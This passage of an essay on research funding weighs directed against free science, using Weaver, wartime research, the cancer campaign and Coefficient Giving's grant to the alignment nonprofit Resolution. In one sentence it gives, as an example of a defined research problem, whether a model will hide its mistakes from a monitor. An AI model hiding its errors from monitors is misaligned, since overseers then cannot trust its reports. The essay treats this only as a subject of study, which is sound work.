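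Funders who lack expertise can rely on advisers. Karnofsky said in 2016 that he had relied most on Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends and fairly junior researchers. He warned that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them too much was risky. They were very good choices, judging by how much earlier than most experts they took recent progress in AI seriously. But an outsider could not have known this at the time, and a funder who happened to have worse advisers would have sounded just as confident.

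Grantmakers now rely on unwritten judgement to allocate much larger sums. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. This process puts decisions closer to the people who know most about a project, as Polanyi would have advised, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Several of the organisation's longest-serving AI strategists, including Cotra, left in 2025. Berger says the organisation increasingly needs researchers who can turn theoretical work into a plan for grants.

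### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, had no training as a biologist when he took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme in 1932. He moved its money towards biology, especially towards people who would study living things with the tools of physics and chemistry. In 1938 he called this work "molecular biology". Governments then paid for much less academic research than they do now, so a foundation of this size could influence a whole field.

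Weaver also influenced what the scientists he funded worked on. In the early 1930s the chemist Linus Pauling was mostly studying the structure of minerals and small molecules. Weaver supported him but made it clear that the foundation was more interested in biology, and Pauling turned to haemoglobin. He went on to discover the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes in proteins, and to show that people with sickle-cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin. The change of subject seems to have been an overall gain to science, contrary to Polanyi's assumption that moving a competent scientist off a problem of his own choosing causes an overall loss.

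The historian Robert Kohler gives Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation considerable credit for the rise of molecular biology. Supporters of concentrated funding can also cite the geneticist George Beadle, who found that the foundation had helped fifteen of the eighteen scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work in the field between 1954 and 1965. But the foundation supported many of the best laboratories, so it would probably have funded many of the winners even if its money had made no difference. If it had funded two-thirds of the plausible winners, for example, we would expect about twelve of the eighteen to have received its money.

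Pnina Abir-Am, another historian, argued in 1982 that the programme's reputation was exaggerated. She thought it mainly brought techniques from physics into biology and was less good at recognising new ideas. In the 1930s the foundation declined to build a Cambridge institute proposed by the biochemist Joseph Needham and colleagues, including Bernal. Britain's Medical Research Council, not the foundation, funded the Cambridge unit where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Other historians have disputed parts of her argument. Weaver probably sped up a change that some scientists were already making, which was still a large achievement.

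His example is encouraging for grantmakers who are not specialists. He bet on a broad idea, travelled constantly to meet scientists, and mostly left them to choose their experiments. He did not think of this as planning, and in 1945 he wrote to the New York Times arguing against planned science.

But Weaver had advantages that an alignment funder lacks. Universities paid many of his scientists' salaries, and chemists who disliked his programme could still recognise a correct protein structure. He also had more time to wait for results. The foundation began supporting Max Perutz's work on haemoglobin in 1939, and Perutz won his Nobel Prize 23 years later, in 1962. Coefficient Giving started funding AI safety in 2015, so the same wait would last until 2038, but Coefficient Giving is already planning for the possibility that AI will transform the world within the next few years.

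## Whether short timelines justify assigning researchers to defined problems

Bernal set no deadline in his case for directing research. People with short timelines can add one, and the argument then runs like this:

1. Little time remains before AI becomes too capable for today's safety methods.
2. Researchers can define the key problems now.
3. They will solve a defined problem faster if somebody assigns them to it.
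4. Most of what they would have found by choosing their own problems will arrive too late to help.

If all four premises are true, funders should assign researchers to defined problems. This holds even if Polanyi was right about how science advances in the long run, because the argument concerns only the research results produced before the deadline.

Short timelines also make it more plausible that researchers can define the problems now. If very powerful AI is three years away, it will probably resemble today's systems, so researchers can look for its likely faults in existing models. Nobody knows what it will look like if it is thirty years away, and today's list of problems may be useless by then.

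### How the deadline changes the answer

The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of spending the same money. Directed work has an 8% chance of solving the problem each year. Free work has a 3% chance in each of the first five years, while researchers find out which questions are worth asking, and a 20% chance each year after that.

| Time available | Directed work succeeds | Free work succeeds |
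|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 28% | 11% |
| 7 years | 44% | 45% |
| 15 years | 71% | 91% |
| Even chance of 4 or 15 years | 50% | 51% |

Each of the first three rows gives 1 minus the chance of failing in every year. Over four years, directed work succeeds with probability 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. Over fifteen years, free work succeeds with probability 1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.8¹⁰, or 91%. Free work overtakes directed work in the seventh year.

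The two methods are almost equally good for a funder that thinks a four-year and a fifteen-year horizon equally likely. Directed work becomes the better choice once the funder puts the chance of the four-year horizon above about 53%.

All this assumes that the funder assigned the right problem. If the chance of that is only 40%, and solving the wrong problem is worth nothing, directed work's chance of success by year four falls from 28% to 11%, and it loses its lead over free work. A funder with any doubt about timelines needs to be more than 40% sure of the problem. If it gives the four-year horizon an 80% chance and the fifteen-year horizon 20%, directed work is the better choice only if the chance of having picked the right problem is at least 74%, because free work does so much better when it has fifteen years.

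The funder could also split its money, as Kitcher's two-approach model would suggest. If half the money buys half of each approach's yearly chance of success, the split succeeds 20% of the time by year four and 82% by year fifteen. That averages 51%, as good as putting everything into free work, and the funder loses less if it has misjudged the deadline.

### Whether alignment is an emergency

Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which "all scientists willingly apply their gifts to tasks of public interest". He gave this exception one sentence and didn't say how to tell when it applies. He presumably thought that emergency work, like any work with an outside purpose, held back the advance of science, and that scientists could choose to accept the loss for a while. So the exception seems to cover scientists who apply what they already know, and it doesn't imply that a planner can get new basic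 knowledge quickly.

American scientists came close to meeting his description during the Second World War. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised civilian research for the war. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the agency's research had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Once the draft had taken more than ten million men, nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform.

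AI researchers have no such common purpose. Many of the people best able to do alignment research are paid to make AI more capable, and others doubt that there is an emergency. If Polanyi meant "all scientists" literally, alignment does not meet his condition.

But the wartime agency also began without everyone's agreement. In June 1940, when the war still seemed distant to most Americans, a few senior scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put researchers to work on weapons. They were right, and waiting for their colleagues to agree would have delayed the work by a year or more. A minority of AI researchers could likewise be right that time is short.

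Bush's group still had to persuade an elected president, and later Congress, which voted the money, whereas a foundation can declare an emergency without persuading anybody. It can also pay people who do not believe in the emergency. A researcher who takes an assigned problem because no other grant is available is not "willingly" applying her gifts in the sense Polanyi seems to have meant. His exception fits researchers who think time is short and volunteer for assigned work, but it is a poor justification for a dominant funder using its share of the money to move everyone else into it.

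### What wartime direction looked like

The best evidence that direction speeds up work on defined problems is the record of Bush's agency, which spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. Radar was its largest programme. Physicists already understood how to send out radio waves and detect their reflections, but existing sets worked badly at the very high frequencies the military needed. In the autumn of 1940, British scientists brought the cavity magnetron to the United States, which solved much of this problem. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then grew from about 20 people to nearly 4,000 and worked on more than 100 radar systems.

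Everyone involved could tell what would count as a solution, since they could test whether a radar set detected aircraft. The researchers also had most of the science they needed. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the agency's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. During a crisis, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

The work on atomic fission started with much less knowledge. The agency's leaders disagreed about whether to fund it, so they asked a committee of physicists with little involvement in the work to review it. In 1942 nobody knew how to make enough material for a bomb, and the agency paid for five methods at once. Researchers gave up on two of them in 1943. The first working reactor, in Chicago, would have had to run for 70,000 years to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. The army's Manhattan Project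 took over this work and built the bomb. People who want a "Manhattan Project" for alignment usually mean a single concentrated push, but it would be a mistake to fund only one method on that model, because the original effort funded several at once.

The agency's medical branch also hedged on penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929. It supported chemists trying to make the drug synthetically, some of whom promised results within months, and it helped companies grow the natural drug from mould. The chemists failed during the war, while production of natural penicillin reached nearly 650 billion units a month by June 1945. Supporting both approaches may have made companies hesitate to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless, but supporting only the chemists would have been far worse.

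Wartime malaria research gives weaker support to the view that directed work produces results in time. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Their best discovery, chloroquine, became a very important treatment, but only after the war. The research helped most by establishing that atabrine, a German drug already on sale before the war, was safe and effective. Soldiers then took atabrine during the war.

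Even in wartime, the agency's contracts usually stated a problem in general terms and left the method to the scientists, which Bush called "giving a man his head". He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes had begun with civilian specialists talking to officers who knew the problem in the field. Gross and Sampat rely partly on accounts by people who ran the agency and had reasons to praise it, so some of this may be flattering, but it does match the surviving contracts. This approach is much closer to assigning researchers to a broad problem than to choosing their individual tasks.

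Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, found that wartime direction also permanently moved American invention towards the technologies the agency had funded. This is some evidence against Polanyi's view that nobody could shape the advance of science, although invention isn't quite the same thing. It should also worry an alignment funder, since an assignment meant to last only for the emergency may influence a field for decades.

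### The American campaign against cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the effort to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976.

A cure for cancer would have been easy to recognise, but finding one was not a defined problem because nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Many scientists suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute spent heavily on looking for them but found none that explained most human cancers. The work did help in a way its planners had not expected. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from the normal cells of birds, which suggested that the important genes were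 in people's own cells.

The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The campaign against cancer probably did a lot of good over fifty years, but anyone who needed results within five years would not have got them.

Planned cancer research did much better with narrower problems. In the 1960s the biophysicist Barnett Rosenberg was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when he noticed that platinum from his electrodes had stopped them dividing. The National Cancer Institute supported trials of one platinum compound, cisplatin. By the late 1970s doctors could cure most men with advanced testicular cancer by combining it with other drugs. A planner can assign trials like these, which test a known compound on a known disease, but would not have assigned Rosenberg's bacteria experiments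 as a way to find a cancer drug.

Cisplatin also shows that free inquiry can produce results in time. Although research that starts today may well miss a four-year deadline, research begun eight years ago for other reasons may be nearly ready. Penicillin and fission both came from earlier work that no war planner had ordered. A funder with little time should therefore look carefully at odd work already under way before moving its researchers to something more obviously urgent.

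Alignment research contains both kinds of problem. Finding out whether a given model will hide its mistakes from a particular monitor is a defined problem, like testing cisplatin. Making sure that an AI far more capable than its overseers will do what they intend is more like curing cancer in 1971, when researchers didn't know what method would work.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A funder that has found the right problem still has to get people to work on it. The US National Institutes of Health usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for topics it thinks they are neglecting. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses this set-aside funding to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

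Getting scientists to change research topics takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the summary of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change in topic at four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. An example in the appendix shows how modest that change is. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers treats a dengue vaccine in monkeys as a very close next project and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV as an average one. The two projects differ by about one standard deviation.

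If an extra $1 million quadruples a scientist's total funding, ordinary funding is about $333,000 a year. At those prices, $40 million would support 120 scientists for a year on topics close to their own, or 30 who had each moved by one standard deviation.

Scientists care about money, but much more about whether a topic fits their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call's topic has roughly 100 times the effect on whether they apply that being at the 80th percentile has.

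These costs do not prove that direction is wasteful, because Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense. The earlier version put the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about equal, a better result for direction than people often assume. But this result measures how much the scientists produced, not whether they solved the agency's problem any sooner, so it only weakly supports the premise that assigned researchers are faster.

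Moving alignment researchers to new problems should usually cost less than moving biologists. One piece of equipment in a biology laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist needs almost no new equipment to change topics. Many people in the field are also too new to have specialised. Established scientists from other subjects will cost the most to move because they have spent twenty years building expertise elsewhere, and they are often the people a funder most wants.

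### AI systems that solve stated problems

An AI system has no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation in an old speciality to protect, so moving it to a new problem takes almost no effort. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published 722 manuscripts of its results. The company sorted them into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

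OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of ten results on problems that had been open for years, in subjects from geometry to cryptography. Finding the solutions would have cost only about $2,000 at the company's prices, or about $200 each. People then worked with the model to write them up, and the model turned each argument into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

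This is much better evidence than anything Bernal had for the premise that direction solves defined problems faster. Suppose AI triples directed work's yearly chance of success in the earlier example, from 8% to 24%, and leaves free work's chance at 3%. Directed work then succeeds 67% of the time within four years, and the funder needs only a 17% chance of having picked the right problem to do better than by funding free work. If AI also triples free work's chance, to 9%, the requirement rises back to 47%. The case for direction therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps researchers find problems as much as it helps them solve the ones they have.

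At the moment AI seems to help more with solving problems than with choosing them. Mathematicians had already chosen and stated the 4,000 questions OpenAI's model worked on, in some cases decades earlier, and could recognise an answer. Alignment researchers have few questions like this. They could write thousands of precise conjectures about learning systems and have a model prove a tenth of them, and still be no closer to a safe AI system if the conjectures left out whatever makes real systems dangerous.

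Cheap proofs may even make it harder to choose good problems. A researcher who can get a proof for $200 no longer has to think as hard about whether a theorem is worth proving as when a proof took a year, and may drift towards whatever is easiest to state. Funders will find it difficult to object to this if the researcher has just solved fifty open problems.

But a funder that can try problems this cheaply doesn't have to choose only one. If researchers can name ten candidates and are 80% sure that the right one is among them, AI could work on all ten, and people would only have to judge which solution mattered. That would greatly weaken Polanyi's objection, but it would also leave much of the judging to a few people.

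### The $160 million bet on Resolution

The largest attempt to act on these ideas is Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to speed up alignment theory with AI. It brings together Timaeus, which started on small grants from Manifund's regrantors, and researchers from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist and earlier helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers.

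Resolution announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had granted it $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers and to services that the whole field uses. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its approach works. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

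In its launch announcement, Resolution said it wanted to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the work went well. It planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution's case starts from its view that AI far more capable than people may arrive in the next few years. It thinks the experiments AI companies now rely on will not show in advance whether such a system is safe. Companies mostly find and fix faults without learning when the fixes will stop working. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where nobody can control the conditions.

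One kind of reason would be a mathematical guarantee that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove it for the neural networks that companies use. It is also studying how models learn, because a better theory of learning might show which moments in training matter most.

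Two recent changes persuaded its founders that AI could now do much of this research. Since late 2025, coding agents have become good enough to run experiments, and models have begun to settle open mathematical questions. The founders think theory is especially suited to automation because proofs give them a second way, besides experiments, to catch false progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but that proofs about simplified systems will always need experimental checks.

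Resolution acknowledges that research judgement is the weakest part of its plan. It thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run through long experience and close mentorship. Today's models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers. Resolution plans to rely on experienced people for it and to collect data on their choices so that models can improve, but it is not confident that this will happen in time. So even an organisation whose $160 million plan depends on automated research does not claim that the key problems are ready to hand over.

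Resolution is also a doubtful example of planned science. Its founders proposed the agenda themselves, and several were already working on it. A handful of research directors will report to Irving but have a lot of freedom to choose their subjects and whom they hire. Possible subjects include using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, theories of learning, and game theory, and the founders are willing to add others.

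Their reason for putting these people in one organisation is closer to Polanyi's thinking than to Bernal's. If separate groups share ideas every six months and three years remain, they will have about six chances to learn from one another, while people in the same building can learn from one another every day. Polanyi's jigsaw helpers also worked fastest in sight of one another, so a tight deadline can justify closer mutual adjustment rather than assigning more researchers to defined problems. The danger, as Zollman's simulations suggested, is that an unlucky early result will reach everybody at once.

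Resolution says it stayed outside the AI companies partly to escape this uniformity. It thinks their safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets". It also wants to be free to "yell" if it finds alignment is too hard. Depending on a single foundation probably leaves it freer to do that than depending on a company that sells AI models, since Coefficient Giving has no product to defend. But Resolution's directors share a funder and a chief, which limits their independence from one another, and a group that Irving and Coefficient Giving both think unpromising will not get a place at Resolution.

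The new organisation may also make it harder for others to work on other problems. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it will compete for them with people starting new groups. It does not currently plan to train researchers who need a lot of mentoring, though they are often the ones with unfamiliar ideas. It has already recruited from the government team that ran the Alignment Project, one of the few other funders able to judge this kind of theory. Its regranting budget and its promise to publish quickly will make up for some of this, but probably not for the loss of a second set of judges.

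### Less time to correct a mistake

The best reply to the urgency argument is that a deadline also shortens the time a funder has to notice that it has assigned the wrong problem. Suppose a funder needs two years to discover its mistake and a third year to move everyone to the right problem. In the earlier example, directed work then has one year left out of four, and its chance of success drops from 28% to 8%. If the deadline is fifteen years away, twelve years remain, and the chance drops only from 71% to 63%. The same mistake reduces the chance of success by nearly three-quarters on the short horizon and by about a ninth on the long one.

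Two years is a fair guess for how long a laboratory would take to recognize that it had chosen the wrong problem. Good Ventures took more than fifteen months, nearly a third of a four-year horizon, to reopen its support for research on digital minds, and that required only one donor to change its mind. A laboratory that has hired 60 people to work on a problem will find it much harder to conclude that the problem was a bad choice.

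Someone with short timelines can fairly answer that caution is also a mistake, because nobody can get back four years spent letting researchers look around. In the example, free work succeeds only 11% of the time by year four. The argument for caution still allows funders to assign problems, but it implies that they should be most willing to do so when the assignment is easy to undo, and that they need more checks on their judgement as the deadline gets closer.

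The wartime agency could review a proposal within a week, and it often wrote contracts for only about six months, then extended them if the work was going well. An alignment funder could assign problems on similarly short, renewable contracts. If it discovered after six months that it had assigned the wrong problem, and needed another six months to move people, directed work would have three of its four years left and a 22% chance of success instead of 8%.

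Short contracts would make it harder to hire people like Daniel Murfet, who gave up a permanent university post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus before helping to found Resolution. A funder could avoid this by guaranteeing salaries for several years while reviewing the assigned problem every six months. The $52 million that Resolution has not yet secured would be a good opportunity to try this. That money currently depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, not on whether it is working on the right problems.

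A review after six months helps only if someone can tell by then that the problem is the wrong one. The agency's leaders could ask physicists who were not deeply involved in fission, and those physicists had their own posts and reputations to go back to. Few people who can judge the most theoretical alignment research are as independent of its funders.
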